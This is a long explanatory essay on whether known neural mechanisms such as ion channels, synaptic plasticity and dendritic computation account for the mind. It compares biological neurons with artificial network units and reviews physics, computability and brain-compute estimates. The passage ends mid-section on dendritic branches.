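# Do known neural mechanisms account for the mind, or do brains contain something machines lack?

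## What neurons do, and what artificial networks leave out

A neuron is a cell that takes in signals from other cells, combines them and sends on signals of its own. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections between them, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. Neuroscientists understand well how a single neuron works, in some respects down to individual proteins. Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI systems, copy only a few features of neurons, yet they hold conversations, write software and prove theorems.

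Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Some hold that the brain's known mechanisms are ordinary physical processes that account for the mind, and that a machine made of different parts could also produce one. Others suspect that the mind depends on a low-level feature of brains that current models of neural computation omit. Proposed features include the neuron's branches, quantum states and metabolism.

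"Mind" here means both cognition and consciousness. Cognition is perceiving, remembering, reasoning, learning and controlling action, all of which we can describe by what a system can do. Consciousness is subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system. Evidence about one may not be evidence about the other.

### One signal through a neuron

A thin fatty membrane separates the salty fluid inside a neuron from the salty fluid outside. Pumps in the membrane push sodium ions out and potassium ions in. Because the resting membrane lets mainly potassium leak back out, the inside settles at about 70 millivolts below the outside. The membrane also contains ion channels, which are proteins with a pore that lets particular ions through. Some of them open or close when the voltage across the membrane changes.

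When inputs from other cells raise the voltage to about −55 to −50 millivolts, sodium channels begin to open and sodium rushes in. That raises the voltage further, which opens more sodium channels, and within about a millisecond the inside of the cell is positive. Then the sodium channels shut off, slower potassium channels open, potassium flows out and the voltage drops back. This brief pulse is the spike, or action potential, and a stronger input does not make it bigger. Current from one patch of membrane sets off the next patch, so the spike travels down the axon, the cell's long output fibre, without fading.

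A neuron either fires a spike or doesn't, but it can signal an amount by how often it fires. Quanta Magazine describes a maggot neuron, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that fires faster the more the animal's body stretches.

The far end of the axon meets other cells at junctions called synapses. When a spike arrives, calcium enters the axon's ending and causes small packets of a chemical, the neurotransmitter, to empty into the gap. The molecules drift across and attach to receptors on the next cell, usually on its dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's inputs. Many receptors are ion channels that open when the transmitter binds. Glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, lets in positive ions and raises the cell's voltage slightly, while inhibitory transmitters lower the voltage or hold it where it is. A single input usually shifts the voltage by far less than the cell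 needs to fire, but shifts from synapses across the cell add up, as do shifts that arrive before earlier ones fade. If the total at the root of the axon reaches threshold, the cell fires. The synaptic weight is how much one neuron's spike changes another's voltage.

### The Hodgkin-Huxley equation

The best-known mathematical account of the spike comes from two physiologists at Cambridge, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*. They worked on the giant axon of the squid, a fibre about half a millimetre thick, and used a technique called the voltage clamp, in which an electronic circuit holds the membrane at a chosen voltage while the experimenter measures the current that flows. From these records they built an equation for the current I through a patch of membrane:

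I = C·dV/dt + gK·n⁴·(V − VK) + gNa·m³·h·(V − VNa) + gL·(V − VL)

V is the membrane voltage relative to its resting value. The term C·dV/dt is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor. The potassium term is the product of the membrane's maximum potassium conductance (gK), the degree to which the potassium path is open (n⁴), and the difference between V and VK, the voltage at which potassium would stop flowing. Sodium has a similar term with two variables, where m tracks the opening of the sodium path and h tracks how much of it has not yet shut off. When the voltage rises, m climbs quickly and h falls more slowly, so the sodium current comes as a short burst. The remaining current is a small, steady leak of chloride and other ions.

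The variables n, m and h run between 0 and 1, and each follows a rule of the same form:

dn/dt = α·(1 − n) − β·n

We can picture n as the share of gates that are open. Closed gates open at rate α, open gates close at rate β, and both rates depend only on the voltage. Potassium passes when four gates are open together, so the conductance is proportional to the fourth power of n, which also delays its rise. About 6 percent of the full conductance is available when n is 0.5, and about 66 percent when n is 0.9. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the exponent because it fitted their data. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the initial delay better, but they judged the improvement too small to justify the extra work.

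Hodgkin and Huxley's model was a success because it derived the behaviour of a whole nerve fibre from a few measured facts about its membrane, with no adjustment to fit the result. They took their equations and constants from voltage-clamp records alone, then calculated what the membrane would do without the clamp. The calculation produced a spike of about the right height and shape, followed by a period in which the fibre was hard to excite again. It also produced a threshold, although nobody had written one into the equations. The calculated membrane fired once its voltage had shifted by about 6 millivolts, compared with about 8 in the real one. To find the speed of conduction, they had to guess a value and integrate numerically, step by step. A wrong guess sent the voltage towards plus or minus infinity, and only one speed brought it back to rest. That speed was 18.8 metres per second,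 compared with 21.2 measured in the fibre.

Hodgkin and Huxley claimed less for their equations than their admirers later did. They called them an "empirical description", thought that equations of a very different form might have served as well, and could not satisfactorily explain why the calculated exchange of potassium was too large. They also did not know what the gates were, and their papers never refer to ion channels, according to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*. Neher and Sakmann confirmed the channels in 1976 with a finer recording technique, and MacKinnon's group crystallized a potassium channel in 1998, according to the chronology in *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective*. The 1952 model had therefore left out a lower-level mechanism, a protein whose electrical effect the equations already captured. This precedent is useful for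 judging later claims about missing ingredients, though one case cannot show that every gap will close in the same way.

### How synapses change

Memories can last a lifetime even though spikes last only a millisecond, so memory must depend on a lasting change in the brain. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that use strengthens the pathways between neurons. The physiological counterpart of his idea is long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after activity. Bliss and Lømo described LTP in 1973 in anaesthetized rabbits. They found that a short burst of rapid stimulation strengthened synapses for hours in the hippocampus, a region needed to form many kinds of memory.

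The most common form of long-term potentiation (LTP) depends on two receptors for glutamate. In *The Quest for the Associative Device for Hebbian‐Like LTP*, Gustafsson recounts how he and Holger Wigström worked out the logic in 1985. The AMPA receptor opens as soon as glutamate binds and produces the ordinary response. The NMDA receptor also binds glutamate, but a magnesium ion plugs its pore at the resting voltage. It conducts well only when glutamate is present and the receiving cell is already strongly active, so it detects when both cells are active together. Calcium then enters at that synapse and switches on enzymes, including CaMKII. As a result, the synapse has more working AMPA receptors or the sending cell releases more transmitter, and the next identical spike has a larger effect. Because the calcium stays local, neighbouring inactive synapses keep their old strength. A companion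 process, long-term depression, weakens synapses.

*Long-term potentiation* (Abraham, Bliss and colleagues, 2024), a review by several of the field's founders, reports that LTP can last up to a year in rats and that neuroscientists had widely accepted synaptic change as the basis of memory by 2013. Much of the early evidence was correlational, but newer experiments alter synapses and test the effect on memory. In *Synaptic potentiation of engram cells is necessary and sufficient for context fear*, Cardozo, de Sousa and colleagues (2025) trained mice to fear a box where they had received a foot shock. In the amygdala, a region involved in fear, synapses on the neurons that had been active during training grew stronger and stayed stronger for at least seven days. When the team gave these neurons a mutant form of CaMKII that weakens synapses, the mice froze much less in the box.

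The team also ran the reverse experiment. They let mice explore a box one day and shocked them on another, so the mice learned no link between the two, and made the neurons that were active each time sensitive to light. Light pulses at 100 per second, a pattern that strengthens synapses, then made the mice afraid of the box, and pulses at one per second removed the fear. The fast pulses produced no such fear when only the box neurons or only the shock neurons were light-sensitive. *Kinase and Phosphatase Engagement Is Dissociated Between Memory Formation and Extinction* describes a related experiment by Nabavi and colleagues, who implanted a fear memory in animals, switched it off by weakening synapses and restored it by strengthening them. These results are strong evidence for simple fear memories in one part of the brain, but weaker support for a general theory of everything an animal learns.

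The standard account is also incomplete at the molecular level. According to *Activity-dependent diffusion trapping of AMPA receptors as a key step for expression*, it remains unclear how LTP raises the AMPA response, half a century after LTP was discovered. In *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology*, Kampa and Maffei (2026) point out another problem, which is that the classical rules require the two cells to be active within milliseconds of each other, while behaviour unfolds over seconds. However, a more recently discovered form of plasticity in the hippocampus strengthens inputs that were active several seconds earlier. Kampa and Maffei also count synaptic change as only one of several ways in which neurons store the effects of experience, since cells also adjust their own excitability and grow or lose contacts.

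### From the cell to the artificial unit

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed treating each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Their unit counts its active inputs and switches on if the count reaches a threshold. With two inputs, it computes "A and B" if the threshold is two and "A or B" if the threshold is one. Networks of such units can evaluate elaborate statements made of true and false parts. The framework was never close to accurate as biology, and the historian Matthew Cobb, whom Quanta Magazine interviewed, calls it "complete rubbish" as a description of how nervous systems connect. But engineers kept it, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron added connections whose strengths the machine adjusted after errors.

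The modern artificial unit is a small step further:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

Each x is an input, and each w is the weight on its connection, a number that represents synaptic strength. The bias b shifts the point at which the unit responds, and f is a fixed nonlinear function applied to the result. A common choice for f turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

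If a unit has inputs of 1, 0.5 and 2, weights of 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.5, the sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7, and the unit outputs 0.7. The negative weight acts like an inhibitory synapse. If the second input rises from 0.5 to 3, the sum falls to −0.3, so the output is 0. Learning consists of changing the weights and the bias. If training moves the third weight from 0.3 to 0.5, the original inputs give 1.1. Most current networks use a procedure called backpropagation, which its inventors did not take from neuroscience, to calculate for all the weights at once which small changes would reduce the error at the final output.

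One can read an artificial neuron's output as a firing rate and its sum as the summation of inputs in a dendrite. The model leaves out nearly everything else in a biological neuron, including how its voltage changes over time, its ion channels, the position of each synapse, and the slower chemicals that change how whole regions respond. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, digital networks also allow a richer range of mathematical operations than biological ones do, such as gates that multiply one signal by another to control what the network keeps.

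### A ladder of models

A series of models between the artificial unit and the living cell restores the biological detail that the artificial unit leaves out. The artificial unit is the simplest in the series. It is easy to train and needs so little computation that networks can use billions of them, but it has no spikes or timing of its own.

A spiking point neuron restores time. A point neuron treats the whole cell as one spot where inputs are summed, and the usual version behaves like a leaking bucket:

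τ·dV/dt = −(V − Vrest) + R·I

Input current I raises the voltage V, which drains back towards rest with a time constant τ. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets V. With a threshold 15 millivolts above rest and a τ of 20 milliseconds, a steady input that would lift the voltage by 14 millivolts never causes a spike. One that would lift it by 20 millivolts causes a spike about every 28 milliseconds, and one that would lift it by 30 causes one about every 14. So the timing of inputs now matters, and a stronger input produces more frequent spikes. But the modeller sets the threshold by hand, and the model represents a spike only by the time at which it occurs.

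Unlike the bucket model, the Hodgkin-Huxley equation gives the spike a mechanism, deriving its threshold, shape and recovery from the cell's channels. A modeller can therefore ask what a drug or mutation that alters one channel would do. The equation still treats the cell as a single point. A cell with only these mechanisms would also run down, as Hodgkin and Huxley observed, because each spike lets in sodium and lets out potassium, and the equation has no pump to reverse the exchange.

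A multi-compartment model represents a real neuron's shape by dividing the cell into many connected pieces, each with its own voltage and ion channels. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) compares each dendrite to a leaky electrical cable. An input far out on a branch reaches the cell body later and weaker than one close in. Branches can also generate local spikes, so the location and order of inputs can affect the neuron's output.

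This kind of detail can reveal differences that a single weight hides. In simulations summarized by Abraham and colleagues, Savtchenko and Rusakov strengthened the synapses of a model hippocampal cell in two separate ways. They either raised the chance of transmitter release or increased the receiving side's response by the same proportion. The larger response was far more effective at making the single cell fire, but in a network, the higher chance of release did more to make cells fire together. An artificial network would typically represent both changes as the same increase in one weight.

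Even at this level of detail, modellers usually add learning as a separate rule. Molecular simulations are meant to derive it, with LTP resulting from the simulated reactions of calcium, enzymes and receptors. These simulations require so much computation that they are limited to small pieces of a cell, often a single synapse. They can also include only reactions that somebody has identified, and according to Kampa and Maffei, it is not yet known which molecules keep a synapse ready for strengthening for several seconds. Most models, at every level of detail, leave out glial cells, the brain's other major class of cells, and the electric fields around neurons.

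Models higher on this ladder resemble the cell more closely, but they are not necessarily more capable. The AI systems that pass examinations and write software use the simplest unit, while a faithful model of one neuron does nothing anyone would call thinking. Srikanth Ramaswamy of Newcastle University, who works on adding biological features to artificial networks, told Quanta Magazine that more detail requires more computing power and that researchers need to find the level at which it becomes useful.

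### Three separate questions

Arguments about missing ingredients often slide between questions that have different answers.

To find out whether anything beyond the known mechanisms is at work in the brain, experimenters would need to look for behaviour in cells or circuits that those mechanisms fail to predict. A long list of what artificial networks leave out does not help answer the question, because the items on it, such as dendritic spikes or diffusing chemicals, are mostly processes that biologists have already found and that a program could in principle include.

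Knowing the brain's mechanisms may not explain cognition, even if none are hidden. Abraham and colleagues suggest that LTP is to natural intelligence what the transistor is to AI. The comparison implies that LTP is important, but it also shows the limits of what LTP can explain. An engineer can know everything about transistors and have no idea how a chess program picks its move, because that depends on how the program organizes millions of them. Similarly, a complete theory of the synapse could leave open how people recognize a face or plan a journey. The failure of known mechanisms to explain cognition is therefore poor evidence that brains contain some new ingredient.

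If models omit a mechanism that matters, a machine could in principle have it too. Quanta Magazine reports a modest example from Ramaswamy, who argues that one can translate what molecules do into algorithms without any chemistry. In preliminary work, his team found that artificial networks learned better when their units fired at different rates. Computers would be unable to have the missing feature only if it were non-computational, meaning that running a program, however detailed, would not produce it.

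Cognition and consciousness differ most on this last question. Cognition is defined by what a system can do. If a program recognizes, remembers and plans as well as a person, it has those abilities, whatever it leaves out of the neuron. An omission matters only if it makes the program do something badly, slowly or with far more resources. Experience is not defined by ability, so equal performance does not establish that it is present. Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever the material, while biological naturalism is the view that consciousness depends on biological properties that computation alone does not supply. Two people could agree on every measurement in this section, and on every ability of a given machine, and still disagree about whether the machine is conscious.

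The Transmitter offers a case that shows the difference. Suppose someone claims that a network running on an ordinary computer is conscious, and the operator then slows the computer's clock, which nobody can do to a brain. The network's answers stay the same but arrive later. If the machine had to catch a ball, it would now miss, but its calculations would be as correct as before. The answers give no clue to what would happen to the experience, if there was one.

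## The view that nothing is hidden

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts* that the brain is made of ordinary parts. The piece is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on the danger of superhuman AI. They admit that scientists do not understand most of the higher-level patterns that allow a brain to think, but deny that this points to a special ingredient. They compare this ignorance to not knowing how a covered coin landed, which is a fact about the people who don't know and not about the coin.

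Our ignorance about the brain is also no evidence that it has nothing machines lack, so this view needs positive support. Some supporters cite what AI systems can already do, but the older arguments for the view do not depend on any machine's success.

### The history of vitalism

Vitalists believed that living things contained something that lifeless matter lacked. In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler synthesized urea, a component of urine, and textbooks often present this as the first time chemistry duplicated a product of life. Lord Kelvin, a pioneer of thermodynamics, nevertheless thought that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". His examples were free will and the growth of generation after generation of plants from a single seed. Biologists have since explained this growth through DNA, which copies itself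 and directs dividing cells. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Kelvin mistook his ignorance for a feature of living bodies, and that people who think intelligence needs extraordinary parts are repeating his mistake.

Wöhler's synthesis of urea is weaker evidence than the textbooks suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note that, according to some historians, it was only one of many steps away from vitalism and played a fairly small role. The dates support those historians, since Kelvin's remark appeared in a book published in 1894, 66 years after the synthesis.

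The larger pattern does not depend on urea, but it is drawn from mysteries that turned out to have familiar explanations, and some mysteries did not. For example, Kelvin calculated in 1862 that the Sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, because no known source of energy could have kept it hot for longer. Geologists thought the Earth was much older, and they were right. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which no physicist of the time knew about. Fusion follows physical laws, so it does not support vitalism. But anyone who said in 1862 that known mechanisms accounted for sunlight would have been wrong.

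Even in biology, heredity was explained by chemistry that nobody in Kelvin's day had discovered. The historical record is therefore good evidence that explaining the mind will not require a special living substance, but much weaker evidence that today's list of mechanisms is complete. The past successes also explained what organisms do. Once biologists knew how a muscle contracts, nothing about contraction remained to be explained. Nobody has had comparable success with subjective experience, so the historical argument supports a mechanical account of cognition better than one of consciousness.

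### The physics of everyday matter

The physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that the brain could not contain a process that is outside known physics today, as fusion was in 1862. He starts from what he calls the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity. This theory is incomplete (it does not explain what dark matter is, for example), but Carroll claims that it is complete for everyday life, including chemistry and biology.

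The argument relies on a feature of effective field theories. Each has a built-in range of energies and interaction strengths within which it applies. Once experimenters have tested a theory across part of that range, they can trust it there without knowing what happens at higher energies.

Suppose an undiscovered particle has a large mass M. In processes at a much lower energy E, it mainly shifts the values of constants that physicists have already measured. Its other effects typically shrink in proportion to (E/M)². Chemical reactions involve up to about 10 electron volts per particle, where an electron volt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. If M corresponds to 10¹² electron volts, which the largest collider can reach, (E/M)² is 10⁻²². A sodium ion crossing a neuron's resting membrane gains only about 0.07 electron volts, so heavy particles matter even less in that process.

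If a light particle interacted with atoms strongly enough to affect a neuron, physicists should already have produced it. A principle called crossing symmetry implies that if an unknown particle can bounce off an electron, the same interaction allows an electron and its antiparticle to annihilate and produce a pair of the unknown particles. The strength of one process determines the strength of the other. Physicists have collided electrons with their antiparticles at energies of up to about 200 billion electron volts and found no such particles. They have also measured how fast the Z boson, a heavy particle that carries the weak nuclear force, decays into particles that escape detection. The rate matches the three known kinds of light neutrino and rules out a fourth.

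A new particle could escape these searches if it interacted very weakly, but then it would pass through the brain without affecting it, as trillions of neutrinos do every second. It could also decay too quickly to carry any influence from one part of a cell to another.

Experimenters have also looked for new forces directly, by measuring the attraction between pieces of metal. At distances above about a tenth of a millimetre, any undiscovered force between ordinary objects must be weaker than gravity, and the gravity between two protons is about 10³⁶ times weaker than their electrical repulsion. The limits are looser at shorter distances, but any new force must still be negligible compared with the electrical forces that move ions and hold molecules together.

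This is a strong argument against new physics in the brain, but it does not rule out undiscovered mechanisms made of known particles. Carroll does not claim that knowing the underlying laws gives us knowledge of higher levels such as biology. Physicists knew the quantum mechanics that governs ion channels decades before anyone confirmed that the channels existed. An undiscovered signalling molecule, or an unknown way for a cell to store information, would not break any law of physics.

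No measurement suggests that atoms behave differently in a neuron than in a test tube. A critic can still ask whether the laws of physics might fail inside a living brain, since nobody has tested them there with a collider. A more serious gap is that physicists disagree about what happens when someone measures a quantum system, and some theories of mind try to use that disagreement.

*The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts* (2020) raises a different objection: a theory can work at one level even if that level does not determine everything that happens there. In a particle physics experiment, the theory describes the collision, but scientists and organizations decide which particles collide. *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020) similarly argues that no single level is causally complete. The current in a neuron depends on the laws of electricity and on which channels are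 in the membrane, which in turn depends on the cell's genes and history. A list of laws is therefore not an explanation of a neuron, but genes and channels also consist of particles. The objection would support a hidden ingredient only if someone showed that particles in a cell move differently from what the laws predict for that arrangement.

Carroll's argument is relevant to consciousness only if consciousness affects how matter moves. Someone who thinks the mind moves ions in ways physics does not predict has to reject the argument, but someone who thinks experience accompanies physical processes without changing them can accept every step.

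### Whether a program could simulate a neuron

If known laws govern everything in a neuron, it seems that a program could calculate what the neuron will do. The gates in the Hodgkin-Huxley equation show how. A program cannot follow a continuous change exactly, but it can advance in small steps of time, Δt:

n(t + Δt) ≈ n(t) + Δt·[α·(1 − n) − β·n]

Suppose 30 percent of the gates are open. If closed gates open at a rate of 0.2 per millisecond and open gates close at a rate of 0.1 per millisecond, the open fraction n is rising by 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.11 per millisecond. After a hundredth of a millisecond, n is about 0.3011. The program then updates the voltage and the rates and repeats the calculation, with smaller time steps giving smaller errors.

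The general form of this idea is the physical Church-Turing thesis. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules, and a universal Turing machine can run any program. In Copeland and Shagrir's *Physical Computability Theses*, the "bold" version of the thesis is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen accuracy. This version builds on proposals that the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram made separately in 1985.

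People often confuse the physical thesis with the original Church-Turing thesis of 1936. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the original concerns effective methods, which are step-by-step procedures a clerk could follow with pencil and paper, and writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand it. *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory* points out that the two theses also need different evidence. The original is a claim about what we mean by calculation, while the physical thesis could be false depending on how nature works. Gualtiero Piccinini's *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* (2007) examines the best-known arguments from the original thesis to the claim that the mind is computational, and finds them unsound.

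Copeland and Shagrir regard the physical thesis as an open empirical hypothesis and discuss several possible counterexamples. In one, two computers sit near a huge rotating black hole, positioned so that one carries out infinitely many steps in what is an hour for the other. Another is true randomness. The logician Alonzo Church showed in 1940 that no program can compute an infinite random sequence, so a physical system that could produce random digits without limit would refute the bold thesis. A third is that physical quantities may vary continuously, since no program can generate the digits of most real numbers. More controversially, Roger Penrose has proposed that human mathematical insight is uncomputable.

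Most of these cases have little to do with neurons. Brains are not near black holes and do not run forever. An engineer can connect a computer to a source of random numbers, and a simulation needs only finitely many digits to reach any chosen precision. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, adds that nobody has shown that a finite observer could get the promised answers from the proposed counterexamples. Still, the claim that a program can simulate any neuron is an assumption. It is reasonable because computers can approximate the equations that describe known processes in neurons, but biologists have not written equations for every process.

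Even a perfect simulation of a brain might not be a mind. The philosopher John Searle (2002) thinks a computer could simulate the brain's operations but denies that running a program is enough for understanding. He argues that he could carry out every step of a program for understanding Chinese without understanding a word of it. A simulation that answers as well as a Chinese speaker still has the speaker's ability to answer. People use thought experiments about replacing neurons one at a time to try to settle whether it also has experience.

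The thesis also leaves open how much computing power a simulation would need. Simulating every atom in a brain is far beyond any computer, so a practical model has to leave things out. The next argument is about how much it can leave out.

### How much detail survives the noise

Molecules in a warm cell constantly collide, individual ion channels open and close at random, and synapses often fail to release transmitter when a spike arrives. If this noise quickly scrambles a feature of brain activity, an animal cannot rely on that feature to carry information, so a model can presumably leave it out.

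London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, tested how far a very small disturbance spreads. They recorded from neurons in the barrel cortex of living rats, the region that processes touch from the whiskers. One extra spike in one neuron produced about 28 additional spikes in the cells it contacts. A cortical neuron usually contacts more than a thousand others, so each fired only a few hundredths of a spike more on average. But if each of those 28 spikes had the same effect, the next round would contain 784. Inhibition limits the total, but the exact pattern of spikes soon differs from what it would have been without the extra spike.

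From this amplification, the team calculated that a neuron's voltage must vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. A resting neuron needs a rise of roughly 15 to 20 millivolts to fire, so the variation is between a tenth and a third of the distance to threshold. London and colleagues concluded that the brain could compute reliably in only two ways. It could use a rate code, which carries information in the number of spikes cells fire over a period, or large, fast jumps in voltage that force spikes at precise times. They found such jumps were very rare, so they judged that the cortex probably uses mainly a rate code. If so, a model could ignore exact spike times and any finer detail that affects only those times.

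Other experiments suggest that the cortex is less noisy than this. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from the barrel cortex of mice that had learned to control their own touches by moving their whiskers. More than 70 percent of spikes came within millisecond-scale windows after a touch. The number of spikes also varied less than it would if the neurons fired at random. For a neuron that averages half a spike per touch, random firing would give a variance of 0.5. The lowest possible variance is 0.25, which occurs when the neuron fires once on half the touches and not at all on the rest. Responses often reached the minimum variance possible for their average spike count. Some of what looks like noise in other recordings may therefore come from unmeasured changes in the animal's behaviour.

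Irregular firing can also be part of a computation. In the model network of *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the output neurons follow a deterministic rule, but their spike times do not repeat from trial to trial. A standard measure of irregularity is the spread of the intervals between spikes divided by their average, which is 1 for random firing. It was 0.97 and 1.06 in the two phases of the simulated task. An experimenter recording from such a network could easily mistake its signals for noise. The model does not show that real cortex works this way.

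*Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* poses a more direct challenge. The researchers used light to add spikes to single neurons in awake, resting mice and watched the surrounding network. As in the rats, the effect spread widely. But the researchers could also decode the response amid the network's large ongoing fluctuations, and it carried information about where the added spikes had come from. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the effects of an extra spike are pure noise, although the experiment doesn't show whether the mouse uses the information.

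A noisy system can also depend on its small-scale machinery even if the exact state of that machinery does not matter. It makes no difference which sodium channel opens first, but a neuron stops firing when exposed to enough tetrodotoxin, the pufferfish poison that blocks these channels. To replace the channels with an equation, a modeller first has to know what they do on average. Some fine detail also survives noise. DNA stores information in the order of its bases, which are less than a nanometre apart, and that order lasts because chemical bonds are much stronger than the jostling around them. The noise argument therefore works only against fast, unprotected signals.

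The evidence from crabs is more encouraging for simple models. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describes work from Eve Marder's laboratory on the stomatogastric ganglion, a small circuit that produces rhythms in crustaceans. Equivalent neurons in different crabs have very different levels of gene activity, but the levels are correlated within each crab. Marblestone infers that many combinations of molecules produce the same working circuit, and that the cell's machinery arrives at one of them. Hodgkin-Huxley-type models reproduce the rhythms very well.

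### How much computation would be enough

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate how much computation a model of the brain requires if it can leave out most molecular detail. Carlsmith sought a number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) per second that would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, not the number needed to copy the brain exactly. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation.

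Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that starts from the brain's mechanisms. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he reasons that a process inside a cell matters to performance only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can therefore omit or summarize the rest. The main calculation multiplies the number of synapses by the rate at which spikes reach each synapse and by the number of operations needed per spike.

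| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per neuron per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes reaching synapses per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP for each arriving spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

One operation is enough to add a synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, and the allowance of 100 leaves room for more complicated effects. To model whether a neuron fires, Carlsmith allows between 100 and a million operations per second. For about 10¹¹ neurons, that again gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The upper figure would be enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, with each neuron treated as a single point. He thinks learning plausibly fits in the same range, but considers it a significant source of uncertainty.

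Carlsmith puts glial cells, electric fields, other chemical signals and any unknown mechanisms in a separate category. He accepts that they may matter to performance, but guesses that they would add little to the total, because each known one is slower, less precise in space, less common or less clearly relevant than ordinary signalling. If a slow chemical signal affects every neuron, and a program has to update its effect on each one ten times a second with 100 operations per update, that adds 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is well within the range. The reasoning is weaker for unknown mechanisms, since nobody can say how fast or common they are.

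The estimate could be too low or too high. A model that had to update every synapse each millisecond, instead of only when a spike arrives, would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second even at one operation per update. But many neurons may be redundant, and evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch for efficiency, so fewer operations might be enough. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower number more convincing.

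Carlsmith also compared his range with estimates from other methods. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had calculated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes about 10⁹ calculations per second. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵. But the retina does more than this, and estimates based on artificial networks that predict the firing of its cells range from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. Carlsmith treats the higher figures as weak evidence that his own range is too low.

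Landauer's principle suggests an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Converting this into a limit on FLOP requires assumptions about how many bits each operation erases, and Carlsmith does not consider the method airtight.

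Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹, a million times as many, below 10 percent. These are personal judgements from 2020. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts but warned that the way he found them may have favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. A computer would also need enough memory, fast enough access to it and the right software, which might be very hard to create.

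According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone, one of those experts, gave a best guess of 10 to 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse. He thought thousands would be very strange, because a synapse contains a limited number of mechanisms and each is somewhat random. He considered it very unlikely that neuroscience rests on a fundamental mistake, but he gave a substantial probability to some basic confusion in his own estimates. Neuroscientists cannot yet watch the molecules at individual synapses, and he acknowledged that better tools might reveal faster changes or more complicated logic.

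Under Carlsmith's assumptions, these numbers show that the known kinds of signalling require no more computation than machines could already supply in 2020, when Japan's Fugaku supercomputer performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They cannot prove that nothing is hidden, because Carlsmith starts by assuming that a powerful enough computer could perform any cognitive task a brain can. The estimate also does not bear on consciousness.

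Carlsmith's total depends on how much computation a single neuron does. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues used a deep artificial network to imitate one detailed model of a neuron. If imitating every neuron in the brain took a network like that, the total could rise to about 10²¹ operations per second.

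## The view that single neurons compute more than the models assume

An artificial unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies one function to the total. Many neuroscientists who study dendrites think a real neuron does much of its computation before it combines all its inputs. Idan Segev of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem calls a single human neuron "an extraordinarily sophisticated computing device" in a press release, Steigman's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell* (2026). If he is right, counting each neuron as one unit when comparing a brain with an AI system underestimates the brain, perhaps by a factor of a thousand. Machines built from simple units might also lack something that human intelligence needs.

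This is mainly a claim about cognition, and about an omitted mechanism that a program could include.

### How a branch can compute

A branch computes something when the effect of one input depends on which others are active nearby. Even a passive branch, with no voltage-sensitive channels, does this to some extent. An open excitatory channel pulls the local voltage towards a fixed value. Once one input has moved the voltage closer to that value, a second input on the same thin branch adds less than the first. Inputs on separate branches reduce each other's effects much less.

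Suppose inputs A and B arrive on one branch, and C and D on another. Each branch delivers one unit of voltage to the cell body whether one or both of its inputs are active, and the cell needs two units to fire. It therefore fires only when it receives A or B together with C or D. A point neuron that only adds its weighted inputs cannot follow this rule. Firing for A with C and for B with D would require the four weights to total at least twice the threshold, but staying silent for A with B and for C with D would require the same weights to total less than that.

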